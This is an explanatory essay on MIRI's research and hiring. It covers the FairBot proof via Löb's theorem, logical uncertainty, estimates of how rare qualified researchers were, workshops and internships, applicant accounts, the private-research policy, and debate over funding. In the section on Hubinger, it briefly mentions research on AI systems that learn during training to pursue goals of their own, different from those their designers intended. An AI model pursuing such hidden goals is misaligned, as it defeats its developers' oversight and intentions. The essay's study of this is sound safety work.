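Löb's theorem shows otherwise. By this theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. The usual proof constructs a sentence that refers to its own provability, much as Kurt Gödel did for his incompleteness theorems. To apply the theorem here, let P be "A and B", the statement that both programs cooperate.

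1. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable, so □A and □B are both true.
2. Since □B is true, F cooperates. Since □A is true, G cooperates. So "A and B" is true.
3. This argument uses only the definitions of the programs and elementary facts about proofs, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then 'A and B' is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
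5. So a proof of B exists, which is what F is searching for, and a proof of A exists, which is what G is searching for. Both programs cooperate.

No step requires F and G to have the same code, so two programmers could write their FairBots separately and the programs would still cooperate. An opponent also can't take advantage of FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, it has a proof that its opponent does too, and as long as Peano arithmetic proves nothing false, the opponent will cooperate and FairBot will never get the payoff of 0.

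The FairBot in this argument is idealised, because no ordinary program can determine in every case that a proof does not exist. A real FairBot would have to stop searching at some limit, which is why MIRI valued Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

The theorem and the method of representing programs inside arithmetic came from logic. A logician could know both thoroughly without asking what they imply about cooperation. That question came from decision theory, as did the payoffs and the idea that a good program should cooperate with programs like itself without being exploitable.

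Decision theory also gives a reason to criticize FairBot, which cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. FairBot gets 2 in that case but could have got 3 by defecting. A more careful program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

This repair also depends on logic. A FairBot defects against a program that always defects, but only because Peano arithmetic cannot prove the false statement that this opponent cooperates. To prove that the FairBot will defect, PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for this check. A decision theorist with no training in logic would be unlikely to see why.

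Soares credits Patrick LaVictoire with the general framework and refers readers to "Robust cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", by Barasz and colleagues. Within this framework, a quick procedure determines how any two such programs will behave towards each other.

### A reasoner that has not finished the proof

An actual program has to act before it has searched through every proof, so it needs to use probabilities. Suppose F must move after checking a million possible proofs and has not yet found the one it needs. What probability should it assign to G cooperating?

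Standard probability theory gives an answer that F cannot use, which is again the problem of logical uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a reasoner who is certain of some axioms must give probability 1 to everything that follows from them. F has read both programs, and "G cooperates with F" is a theorem about them, so F should have been certain of it from the start.

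Simply allowing F to be uncertain is not enough, because F also has to decide what to do. Let q be the probability that G cooperates if F cooperates, and r the probability that G cooperates if F defects. With the payoffs above, the expected values are

cooperate: 2q

defect: 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r.

Cooperating is better when q − r is more than ½. For example, if q is 0.9 and r is 0.2, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.4.

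But F's own cooperation is a theorem too, so standard probability theory gives "F defects" a probability of 0. Calculating r would require dividing by that 0, so r is undefined. Some decision theorists would object for another reason. They think F should consider only what its choice causes, and its choice does not cause G to do anything, because each program has already read the other's code. On this view, q and r are equal and F should defect.

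Someone working on this problem would need logic to see that F's cooperation is a theorem, and probability theory to see why the ordinary definition of r fails. They would also need decision theory to judge whether r was the right quantity to ask for. Logical induction later helped with the uncertainty but didn't settle what F should do.

### Did one person need all of it?

The example is good evidence for bringing the fields together but weaker evidence for requiring each person to know all of them. The FairBot argument takes less than a page, and either a logician or a decision theorist could learn the half they didn't know in a few weeks. The hard part was noticing that an old theorem about provability was relevant to cooperation. Two specialists who talked often enough might have noticed it, and "Robust cooperation" had several authors.

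A commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* asked why MIRI seemed to be planning a team with one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, and several mathematicians, rather than equal numbers of each or a balance of skills in every recruit. The commenter also asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes, and thought MIRI should not build the team if it could not find a second person like him.

MIRI's small size was probably part of the problem. A university department with thirty members can employ someone who knows only model theory, because colleagues will bring them problems that need it. In 2014 MIRI had three researchers, and a specialist who relied on the other two to find suitable questions would have taken up much of their time. A larger MIRI could have hired narrower people, so the mix mattered most for its first few hires.

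### How rare was the mix?

The 2012 estimate of nearly zero comes from adding one requirement to another, and it's easy to go wrong with this kind of reasoning. The tempting method is to guess what fraction of people meet each requirement and multiply the fractions together. That works only if the requirements are unrelated. The correct formula for three requirements is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

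The table uses invented figures for 10,000 people with advanced training in mathematics or computer science, and assumes that one in ten meets any given requirement. It compares how many people remain as requirements are added if the requirements are independent, and how many remain if they tend to go together, so that half of the people who meet the earlier ones also meet the next.

| Number of requirements | People who qualify if the requirements are unrelated | People who qualify if half of those remaining meet each further one |
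|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 250 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 31 |

With six requirements, the number in the 2012 list, the two answers differ by a factor of about 3,000. Simple multiplication suggests that an employer would have to search a hundred such populations to find one candidate, while the other answer implies that one population has enough candidates to staff MIRI several times over. Knowing that a tenth of the population meets each requirement isn't enough to determine how many people meet all of them. With three requirements, the number could be anywhere from none to 1,000.

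Some of the skills MIRI wanted go together. Anyone who has studied Gödel's theorems properly has also learned some computability, since courses usually teach the two side by side. People who know one of logic, computation and probability are much more likely than the general population to know the other two.

Other requirements may work against each other. The commenter who wanted a better balance of skills also argued that a highly rational person would be very uncertain about morality, and so might not come across as especially altruistic. Such a person would probably think that working on AI risk was the best thing to do for now, but would be ready to change their mind. If that is right, asking for both deep commitment and unusual rationality could leave fewer people than you would expect from multiplying the proportions who have each trait.

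Mathematical talent might similarly conflict with willingness to stay, because the best mathematicians tend to have the best outside offers. The evidence in the comments is thin and mixed. A silver medallist from the informatics olympiad had often heard from finance firms and technology start-ups, while a gold medallist in mathematics had received no such calls in twenty years.

MIRI's documents contain no measurements of how often these traits occur together. Without them nobody can calculate how many people met the bar, so the estimate of nearly zero was a guess. It also counted only people who already had every trait, including the commitment to AI risk that MIRI was planning to teach. More people must have been able to qualify after a year of study and discussion, though how many more depends on how well judgement can be taught.

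### A field that already taught much of it

Universities were already training some people in roughly this mix. Formal epistemology uses logic and probability to study what a reasoner should believe. Mathematical philosophy is broader and covers any use of mathematics to answer philosophical questions. Carnegie Mellon University's philosophy department offers a doctorate in logic, computation and methodology, and Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich has had a centre for mathematical philosophy since about 2010. The University of California, Berkeley, in MIRI's home city, has run a joint doctoral programme in logic and the methodology of science since the 1950s.

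Philosophers had also worked on some of MIRI's problems long before MIRI did. Ian Hacking published a paper in 1967 on how to relax the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice, has been a standard topic in decision theory since Robert Nozick wrote about it in 1969. Soares's guide includes several readings on it.

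MIRI knew about formal epistemology. In the comments on *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, Muehlhauser called turning philosophy into mathematics a key feature of the field. He and Helm had left it off the main list because they could not find a standard course or textbook they would strongly recommend. That is a sensible reason to leave a subject off a student reading list, but it has little bearing on whether to recruit people who already work in it. A recruiter could start with the names on conference programmes and recent doctoral theses.

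These fields would not have solved MIRI's problem by themselves. They are small, and most people in them had no particular interest in AI risk. Their questions also differ from MIRI's. Much of formal epistemology is about what an ideal reasoner would believe, whether or not any physical machine could reason like that. MIRI wanted to understand a program of limited size that is part of the world it reasons about. Some philosophers would have found this a fascinating extension of their work, and others would have thought it belonged to computer science.

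MIRI's staff did not always describe the work in the same way. Soares compared it to pure mathematics, but MIRI told people who asked about working there that a typical mathematician would not think of it as mathematical research, and that it was more like theoretical computer science with an unusual amount of logic. Candidates could reasonably have been unsure which field MIRI wanted to recruit from. But whole academic programmes combine these subjects, so it is hard to believe that almost nobody had the technical skills, though the judgement MIRI wanted may still have been scarce among their graduates.

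### How the bar changed from 2018

In the *2018 Update*, Nate Soares wrote that MIRI "used to require extremely close fit of our hires on research taste", meaning their judgement about which questions matter and which approaches are promising. He thought MIRI could now relax this requirement somewhat, because the new programme gave its researchers a clearer idea of what to work on next. Such a strict standard could have selected for good judgement or only for familiar opinions.

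The change was a matter of degree, as MIRI still wanted people who were scientifically innovative and "fairly close on research taste". Soares told readers who were not excited by logical induction or by functional decision theory, another of MIRI's theories, that they probably would not like the new work either. Soares said many existing staff had backgrounds in physics, especially fundamental physics, and the programmers among them tended to be interested in type theory, formal logic or probability. He thought they shared a desire for humanity to survive and a taste for getting the foundations of things right.

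The technical requirements widened more clearly, since MIRI could now use good engineers as well as mathematicians. In March 2019, MIRI added a note to Soares's guide telling people with a programming background that they could apply for engineering posts without any prior knowledge of its research. This lowered the bar, but only for the new programme.

The 2019 note included advice from Scott Garrabrant about what mathematics to learn for agent foundations. He had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. He also suggested learning enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. A fixed point is something that a process leaves unchanged, as squaring leaves the number 1 unchanged. Theorems that guarantee such points appear throughout mathematics, and the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem is an example of a fixed point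 in logic. Under this advice, a specialist who had spent ten years on one subfield would have had no great advantage over a curious student who had sampled a dozen.

By June 2022 MIRI was hiring less, "though not zero", according to another note in the guide. It recommended resources on independent research to people who wanted to contribute, and suggested that anyone with further questions contact Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a separate alignment group.

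Around the same time, someone suggested online that MIRI should hire many more second-rank researchers. A staff member replied that MIRI was looking for two kinds of people. Its top priority by far was people who could come up with promising new ideas for alignment, and it had found them to be rare. It advised them to post their ideas on LessWrong first. MIRI meant to make sure that anyone whose ideas had even "a shred of hope" received funding, from MIRI or someone else.

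MIRI also wanted executives who could run large alignment projects mostly on their own. Yudkowsky had several ideas that he did not have time to supervise. An executive would have to grasp what was hopeful in one of them after relatively little discussion with him, then build a project around it without losing the point. MIRI compared the difficulty of finding such people to that of finding good company founders, except that these founders would also have to care about a project someone else had thought of. The best way for a candidate to show this ability was to take on MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project, which was collecting stories annotated with the reasoning behind them to train AI systems.

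Neither description mentions logic, probability or any other subject. MIRI had stopped specifying what candidates should know and was asking for ideas or projects it could judge directly. A candidate could in principle meet this standard without having heard of Löb's theorem, while even a mathematician who had worked through the whole reading list would still need a new idea that MIRI's senior staff found hopeful.

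## How MIRI recruited, and how many researchers it gained

Soares wrote in his research guide that researchers generally joined MIRI's team either by attending a workshop and building a relationship with the staff in person, or by making progress on an open problem by themselves and telling MIRI about it.

People applied for workshops through an online form. Soares warned them that places were limited and that the next workshop might be a long way off. People working alone could use the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website where researchers discussed rough, partial results. Soares advised them to read the posts, see which problems others were working on, solve one and post a link to the solution. He called this the fastest way to start contributing, though he admitted the posts could be "quite opaque" because the forum was mainly for researchers who already shared a background.

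Candidates who solved an open problem showed mathematical ability and an interest in MIRI's questions, and MIRI needed little time to evaluate them. But they had to do the work unpaid, with no promise of a job. Workshops required less work from candidates but more from MIRI's researchers, and MIRI had only three in mid-2015.

### Workshops for mathematicians

MIRI began holding research workshops in 2012. Invited mathematicians spent several days working on its open problems, and MIRI looked for possible hires among them. The workshops continued after the team had grown. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* mentions several in 2017, including one on the research agenda of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI.

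This table lists the research hires that MIRI named in its hiring announcements from 2014 to early 2020. The total is a rough upper limit on how many researchers these workshops can have produced.

| Year | Research hires | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Fallenstein, Soares | 2 |
| 2015 | LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch, Garrabrant | 4 |
| 2016 | Demski | 1 |
| 2017 | Eisenstat, Herreshoff, Liptrap, Tarleton | 4 |
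| 2018 | Shlegeris, Weinstein-Raun, Payor, Kmett | 4 |
| 2019 | Hubinger, Schlatter, Kennedy | 3 |
| Early 2020 | Nix | 1 |

The table lists 19 names, or 20 with Yudkowsky, which is the size MIRI expected its research team to reach in February 2020. But some researchers had left by then, so MIRI must have hired a few people who are not in the table.

The first nine, up to Herreshoff, joined to do mathematical research. Even if all nine had come through the workshops, that would be fewer than two researchers a year between 2013 and 2017. But Garrabrant and Demski were research associates before they joined full-time, so MIRI could judge them by their research as well as by meeting them.

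Nine is a small number, but MIRI never had many posts to fill in those years. It paused its search for candidates after doubling the team in 2015, and in 2016 it was unsure how many salaries it could promise. A workshop held during such a pause could have led to no hires even if it was full of suitable people.

### Summer fellows and local groups

From 2015 MIRI also ran a summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. It was meant to bring promising people towards MIRI's research. In 2018 it lasted two and a half weeks. Demand for it grew quickly, according to MIRI:

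| Year | Applications | Places | Places per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| 2018 | More than 170 | 30 | Fewer than 18 |

MIRI called the 2018 applicants an "extremely strong" pool. The programme was more mathematical that year than the year before, and the fellows published a burst of blog posts at the end. One was about dependent type theory, and another argued that an agent that learns from human behaviour can't learn values that humans have not yet learned.

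Applications more than tripled in a year, which is evidence against a general lack of interest in this kind of work. MIRI turned away about 140 people in 2018, and some of them were probably good, since the pool was strong. However, applying to spend part of a summer with MIRI is much easier than doing original research there, so these figures measure interest better than ability.

MIRI said the 2018 fellows programme started collaborations among the fellows and between fellows and MIRI staff, but it mentioned no hires from the programme in its review of the year. In 2019, MIRI said the programme played a similar role to its workshops for programmers but focused more on mathematicians. It was considering a shorter format for 2020.

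MIRIx was a much looser arrangement of local groups that met to talk about MIRI's research, with MIRI paying for their meals and snacks. A former MIRI employee described the scheme in a reply to the blog post *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*. The employee had handled organisers' requests, which involved changing contact details, removing people from the list and processing reimbursements. The employee thought the public list of groups was out of date because it still showed an organiser in Canberra who had moved to Britain.

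In March 2019 MIRI was still suggesting MIRIx groups to people who wanted others to study with. Yet its review of 2018 lists its recruiting activities, with their costs, and leaves MIRIx out. Any hires the groups led to would be hard to trace, because someone who went from a local group to a workshop and then to a job would look like a success for the workshop.

### Three people who got jobs

Nick Tarleton, who had studied computer science and decision science at Carnegie Mellon University, took part in the first summer fellows programme in 2015. There he studied the consequences of various goals proposed for AI systems. MIRI hired him as an engineer in 2017. By then he had been lead architect at Quixey, a search start-up. A count of the programme's hires made in 2016 would have missed him.

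Ben Weinstein-Raun joined more quickly. He was a software engineer who had spent two years at the self-driving car company Cruise Automation when he attended one of the new workshops for programmers. MIRI (2018) announced that he had joined on 1 September 2018 and said the workshop had "eventually led to him coming on board". The workshops had begun only that February, so he joined at most about seven months after attending.

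Evan Hubinger came to MIRI as a research intern. With Garrabrant and three outside collaborators, he wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", about AI systems that learn during training to pursue a goal of their own, which may differ from the one their designers were training them for. MIRI said work on the paper had clarified its own thinking. Hubinger, who had also designed a programming language and interned at OpenAI, joined the staff in 2019.

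He took both of the routes into MIRI that Soares described, working alongside the staff and producing a result on one of MIRI's problems. His case is also the easiest for an outsider to assess, because anyone can read the paper on which he was lead author. Weinstein-Raun's is harder to assess because only the people at his workshop know what he did there.

### The drive for engineers

Most of the hires after the first nine had worked in software. Jesse Liptrap, one of the first two engineers, had spent four years at Google and held a doctorate in mathematics. In late 2018, MIRI announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, the Haskell developer, and James Payor (MIRI, 2018). Payor had studied at MIT, spent three years at a software start-up and won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics.

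By November 2018, MIRI had relaxed its demand for a close match in research taste and was looking for people who thought naturally in mathematics or code and were about as capable as a very good Google programmer. Nate Soares told readers they did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning, research experience or "a 1-in-a-million test score".

MIRI met such people mainly through AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops it ran with CFAR. Over four and a half days, participants heard about AI risk and the work of MIRI and other safety groups, and practised some of CFAR's reasoning techniques. MIRI held eight workshops in 2018 and eight more in 2019, and planned ten for 2020.

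Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who had joined MIRI's research staff, handled much of the recruiting. He had been the first employee of Triplebyte, a company that tests programmers for employers. The workshops were open only to people he judged "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar", though the organisers also hoped some participants would go on to other AI safety groups.

Kmett brought in people through his contacts in functional programming. He says he attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with the computer scientists and mathematicians he knew without giving them the wrong impression of MIRI. His post also shows that MIRI could be flexible with someone it wanted. He continued his own projects that needed outside feedback, helped with MIRI's private projects when they were close to his expertise, and said Soares gave him a lot of freedom to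 choose his work.

MIRI also took more interns, with six in the summer of 2018 and three later in the year, each for about two and a half months. The summer group concentrated on tiling agents, one of the older mathematical problems, so not all of this was for the new programme. The internships cost roughly $170,000, or about $7,500 per intern per month. MIRI said it could now offer better pay and so attract people it would otherwise have struggled to get, especially engineers.

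By May 2019 MIRI wanted to hire three of the nine interns and had made formal offers to two. That is a high proportion, but MIRI had already chosen the interns carefully. It says four participants in the 2018 workshops took internships, so for some interns the internship was the second or third round of selection.

### Stipends for changing career

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends to support promising programmers and other technically skilled people while they spent three to six months preparing to move into AI safety. The grant was meant to make the move easier, since some programmers would have had to leave a job before they knew whether the field suited them.

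MIRI took no formal applications, and Shlegeris chose the grant recipients. In 2018, MIRI made two grants totaling $54,000 of the $150,000 available, which left nearly two-thirds unspent at the end of the year. At that average grant size, the full amount would have paid for five or six people.

Carroll Wainwright, one of the two recipients, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a different nonprofit. The grant was for careers in AI safety generally, so this counts as a success under its terms, but it did not add to MIRI's team.

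### Hires per attendee

The AIRCS workshops are the only programme whose published numbers allow a rough estimate of the hiring rate. An organiser put attendance at about 15 people per workshop in a reply to a participant's blog post. At that size, the eight workshops in 2018 would have had about 120 places. MIRI reported in its review that one participant from that year joined full-time, presumably Weinstein-Raun, and that four became interns.

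In December 2019 MIRI said that the people it hired or gave job trials typically came from the workshops. It had gained eight research staff in two years, including one on a six-month trial, so at most eight came through a workshop in that period.

| What is counted | People | Places | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time hires from the 2018 workshops | 1 | About 120 | 1 in 120 |
| Full-time hires and interns from the 2018 workshops | 5 | About 120 | 1 in 24 |
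| All growth in research staff, 2018 and 2019 | 8 | About 240 | At most 1 in 30 |

These are estimates. The figure of 15 fits later workshops best, and earlier ones may have been larger. Some people also attended more than once, so there were fewer individual participants than places filled.

At the end of 2019, MIRI hoped to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021. At one hire per 30 workshop places, it would have needed 300 places, the number that ten workshops a year for two years would have provided. At the 2018 rate of one hire per 120 places, it would have needed 1,200 places, or 80 workshops.

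They tell us very little about how rare suitable people were. Let T mean that a programmer clears MIRI's technical bar and H that MIRI hires them. Since MIRI hires only people who clear the bar,

P(H) = P(T) × P(H, given T).

Shlegeris invited only people he thought probably met the technical standard. The workshops can therefore be used to estimate P(H, given T) for the sort of person who would accept an invitation, but not P(T), the proportion of programmers who are good enough.

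The number of openings also limited the hiring rate. MIRI wanted to hire ten people over two years and had about 240 places at its workshops. Even if every participant had been ideal and eager to join, it would have hired only one in 24. Its actual rate of up to one in 30 was not far below that, so the low rate alone does not show that MIRI was extremely choosy.

This excuse is weaker for 2018 alone. MIRI still had most of its ten posts open that year, and it had met about 120 people whom its recruiter thought technically good enough. In May 2019 it published an estimate that about ten participants had good prospects of joining within a year, but it added only about six research staff by all routes between then and February 2020. Technical skill does not seem to have been the obstacle. The participants who did not join may have been uninterested in the job or unwilling to move to Berkeley,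 or MIRI may have judged them unsuitable for other reasons.

The rates also don't measure the workshops' effect, which depends on how many of the same people MIRI would have hired without them. Weinstein-Raun might have applied for an engineering post anyway, and Hubinger already had a published paper.

### What private research cost in recruiting

MIRI stopped publishing most of its work while it was trying to attract more people. In November 2018, Nate Soares announced that new results would stay inside the institute unless the staff decided to release them. He explained that some alignment insights might also help people build more powerful AI, that writing for outsiders took time away from research, and that researchers said they thought more freely when they knew nobody outside would hear their ideas.

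Soares expected substantial drawbacks if MIRI shared less of its work. The first he listed was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations and see which ones went well. He said MIRI would work hard to make up for this, then described the workshops, internships and stipends.

The policy made it harder to join by solving an open problem, because the new programme's problems were private. The older mathematical research remained more open. In 2018 Garrabrant and Demski published "Embedded Agency", an introduction to this research, and Garrabrant wrote a set of exercises for newcomers. But much of that work became private too. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would publish in five research areas during 2018, and the published work fell short of his predictions in three. MIRI noted that it had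 kept more of its research private than he had expected.

Candidates also had to decide whether they wanted a job that MIRI could describe only in general terms. They could learn that the new work involved Haskell, type theory and more transparent ways of building AI, but not what they would do from day to day. For the projects MIRI was most excited about, they had to live in Berkeley, so it was hard for anyone elsewhere to try the work before moving.

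No one can count the people who lost interest for these reasons. The policy did not stop MIRI from hiring engineers, since most of the growth towards its target came after the announcement. But MIRI was also spending much more on recruitment by then, so it might have grown faster without the policy. The policy probably affected mathematicians more than engineers, because mathematicians had previously relied on public problems to prove themselves.

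### An applicant at a workshop

The blog post *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI* describes the process from an applicant's perspective. Its author had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines, and had some programming experience. In February 2019 he saw a message from Shlegeris urging software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. He didn't quite fit either description, but he decided to let MIRI judge.

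He went through five stages:

1. He took an online programming quiz run by Triplebyte, which he found extremely easy.
2. In an hour-long call with a MIRI researcher, he talked about his background and his reasons for applying.
3. A second call tested him on computer science and programming and included a short exercise. He got some answers wrong.
4. He did a programming task that took 14 hours over two days. MIRI paid him for it, and he earned more in two hours than a doctoral student in France earned in a day.
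5. MIRI flew him to California for an AIRCS workshop.

The workshop was the stage Shlegeris found difficult. CFAR's exercises asked participants to work on a real problem from their own lives, and one of his biggest was that he had no job. In sessions called circles, participants told the group what they were feeling at that moment. He therefore had to talk openly about his worries in front of people who might be deciding whether to hire him. A MIRI researcher told him not to think of the workshop as a job interview. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI did not want to go further with him for the time being.

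By the end the applicant still did not know what he would have done at MIRI. He was also not convinced that advanced AI was as dangerous or as close as the staff believed, and had said so throughout. One staff member told him his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks. He guessed this was why MIRI had turned him down.

Shlegeris replied that the applicant was "a really smart, good programmer" who had done well on the two-day task. His best guess before the workshop was that the applicant did not know enough about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, but he invited him as a gamble. The workshop confirmed his guess. Shlegeris also thought the post misinterpreted several things people had said, and the applicant agreed that his memory of five intense days might be faulty.

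Kmett, who had met him at the workshop, regretted that the recruitment had gone no further. He wrote that an expert on logic and automata theory was exactly what he had needed at the time.

By both men's accounts, MIRI turned down someone who had passed its technical tests and knew a good deal of logic but lacked a background in AI safety, which a person can learn. Programmers could apply without knowing MIRI's research, but background evidently still mattered when MIRI decided whom to hire.

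One rejection can't show that MIRI was wrong. He had doubts about the purpose of the work as well as gaps in his reading, and MIRI could reasonably prefer someone who already shared its concern. The organiser who replied to him also pointed out that the workshops were not just for MIRI's recruiting. She thought job applications might always be a little awkward, but said the team kept making small changes in response to feedback, which seemed to be slowly helping.

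### An application left open

The other account is by a woman who applied from abroad on 26 February 2020. She wanted to become a researcher eventually, and thought a software engineering job would be the easiest way in. She took the Triplebyte quiz on 2 March. A week later Triplebyte told her she had done particularly well, and on the same day Shlegeris sent her a rejection. He included a list of tasks she could do to impress him and get back into the process, each of which looked like about a week's work.

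She did one of the tasks, sent it in and reminded him that the deadline for a common type of US work visa was approaching. She got no reply before the deadline. She later learned that MIRI could apply for such visas at any time of year, and wrote that she could have applied for another job there if she had known.

Two months later Shlegeris told her that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed. In early 2021 she asked about this publicly on LessWrong. Shlegeris gave her general advice about finding a job in AI safety, and MIRI changed its job advertisement to say that the pandemic had slowed hiring. She found work in machine learning in Germany and later joined a training programme for alignment researchers in the United States. When she wrote her account, MIRI had still not contacted her.

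The applicant did not believe the pandemic could explain such a long delay, especially as MIRI had hired at least three other people in the meantime. She suspected that MIRI had stopped needing programmers by the end of February 2020 and then used the pandemic as an excuse.

The first half of her suspicion is unlikely, because less than three months before she applied, MIRI had said it wanted about ten more research staff and would hold ten workshops in 2020 to find them. Her suspicion fits the later part of the delay better. In 2021 a MIRI board member told her that some research programmes were also hiring less because they were reconsidering their direction, which was unrelated to the pandemic.

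The former employee who described MIRIx offered a more ordinary explanation. MIRI kept a record of its applicants, but nobody was assigned to check whether it had forgotten any of them, and it had no targets for how quickly to reply. Deciding whether to reject someone was harder than sending the rejection, because many applicants were borderline or did not fit any category MIRI was recruiting for. Some of them waited a long time for an answer, and some never got one. Looking back, the former employee would have told them that they were on a waiting list and had perhaps a one in ten chance of hearing more within three months.

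This reply is more informative about the claimed shortage than the applicant's own story, because it describes how MIRI treated a whole group. MIRI had a backlog of borderline candidates whom it had neither rejected nor properly assessed. Some may have been false negatives, people who could have done the work but never got the chance, but MIRI did not find out how many. Assessing them would have taken time from staff who already had too much to do, just as running workshops had in 2015.

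### The end of the hiring drive

In March 2020, MIRI moved most of its operations from Berkeley to more rural areas because of the pandemic, and its staff worked remotely more often. Researchers who lived and worked together there reported getting quicker feedback and changing course more readily. The biggest change was away from the research MIRI had been hiring engineers to do.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that this research had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and that MIRI was scaling it back. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares thought the project had largely failed, but he did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He also felt that the work had gone too slowly, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive.

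MIRI had come close to its hiring target, but progress was slower than expected in 2019 and 2020. Soares did not include a lack of engineers among the causes he suggested, though the project might have gone even more slowly with a smaller team.

Some of the people MIRI had recruited left because the change moved it away from the work they were particularly suited to. Others tried to rescue parts of the research or went on to different experiments. MIRI thought it might support several unrelated approaches, or explore for a while and then commit to a completely new one. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans to show donors first.

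The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year was mathematical. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, and Alex Appel had worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true hypothesis may not be among those being considered. Appel had been a MIRI summer intern in 2018. MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, so these examples are not a fair basis for comparison with the engineers' private work.

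MIRI's hiring slowed in the spring of 2020, at first because of the pandemic. By the end of that year, MIRI no longer had the programme for which it had wanted most of its new staff. The AIRCS workshops did not resume when vaccines became available. In October 2021, one of their organisers wrote that the workshops had stopped mainly because MIRI had discontinued the research programmes it had sponsored them to recruit for, and less because of the pandemic. In June 2022, MIRI was still not running the workshops, but said it might hold more in future.

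## Whether more money and better recruiting could have found researchers

By 2022 MIRI had enough money for several years and was hiring few people. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers interested in AI risk, asked why it didn't spend the money on researchers. *Have You Tried Hiring People?* (2022), a LessWrong post, reprinted their discussion and argued that the obvious remedy for a shortage of qualified applicants was to raise salaries until enough applied.

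Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk who did not work for MIRI, gave the main reply. He was sure that MIRI had "a massive pile of funding" and was desperate for useful research, but it was a mystery to him why the money did not produce the research. His tentative explanations add up to an argument with four premises:

- A small number of people do nearly all the valuable research.
- An expert needs a lot of time to tell whether research in this area is any good.
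- People who come mainly for the salary do weak work.
- Experts run out of time before MIRI runs out of money.

Yudkowsky defended a more pessimistic version that June in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons he expected advanced AI to kill everyone.

### How unevenly research talent is spread

Kokotajlo's numbers for the differences between researchers are guesses, not measurements, and he followed them with "Or something like that". This table sets the researcher at the 80th percentile to 1 and calculates the other values from Kokotajlo's multiples.

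| Researcher | Guessed productivity |
|---|---|
| 70th percentile | Worse than useless |
| 75th percentile | Practically nothing |
| 80th percentile | 1 |
| 85th percentile | 10 |
| 90th percentile | 100 |
| 95th percentile | 1,000 |
| The best | 100,000 |

The general pattern is better supported than these figures. In *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, Aguinis and O'Boyle (2014) argue that individual performance follows a power law, with a few people producing a disproportionate share of the output. Managers have long assumed a normal distribution, with most people close to the average. The paper is about work in general and is not evidence for a factor of 100,000 in alignment research.

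If the guess is still right, MIRI has good reason not to hire fairly able people in bulk, but also reason to spend much more on looking for the best. If a researcher at the 95th percentile is worth $200,000 a year to MIRI, the best one is worth $20 million. A search costing $100,000 would, on average, pay for itself within a year if it had a 1 in 200 chance of finding that person, leaving aside their salary and the time spent assessing candidates. So uneven talent makes money less useful only if MIRI can't recognise the best people.

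### Recognising good work

Kokotajlo thought that paying for results works when they are easy to measure, but that otherwise somebody has to read the report, check its facts and listen to the author's reasons for thinking it matters. A logician can check a proof about self-reference without knowing anything about AI risk. MIRI also needed to know whether the theorem brought anyone closer to a safe machine, which is much harder to judge.

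In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that the whole field of AI safety had no way to recognise real progress if it happened, and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He also rejected the idea of paying "$5 million apiece" to geniuses from other fields. His reasons were that:

- such people had proved themselves in fields where results quickly turn out right or wrong, and might do worse without that feedback
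- they had chosen fields where others could easily see their talent, even if humanity needed them elsewhere
- the ability he was looking for was rare, so any given genius probably lacked it.

He added that the geniuses could not tell good alignment work from bad, and that funders couldn't either unless he supervised them and checked everything, which he did not have the stamina to do. He conceded that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who were interested and well read in the subject, had a better chance than someone picked at random.

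The rarity argument shows that most such hires would fail, but a supporter of the idea could accept that. If each of 20 eminent recruits had an independent 5% chance of making a major contribution, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At $5 million each, they would cost $100 million, which was far more than MIRI had but within what the wider effective altruism movement was thought to have. Hiring them would still be a poor gamble if nobody could tell which recruit had succeeded.

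An outside reviewer's praise for logical induction helped MIRI win its largest grant of 2017, so Yudkowsky was not the only person who could recognize good work in the field. But logical induction was a finished result with proofs, and a recruiter has to judge people before they have produced one.

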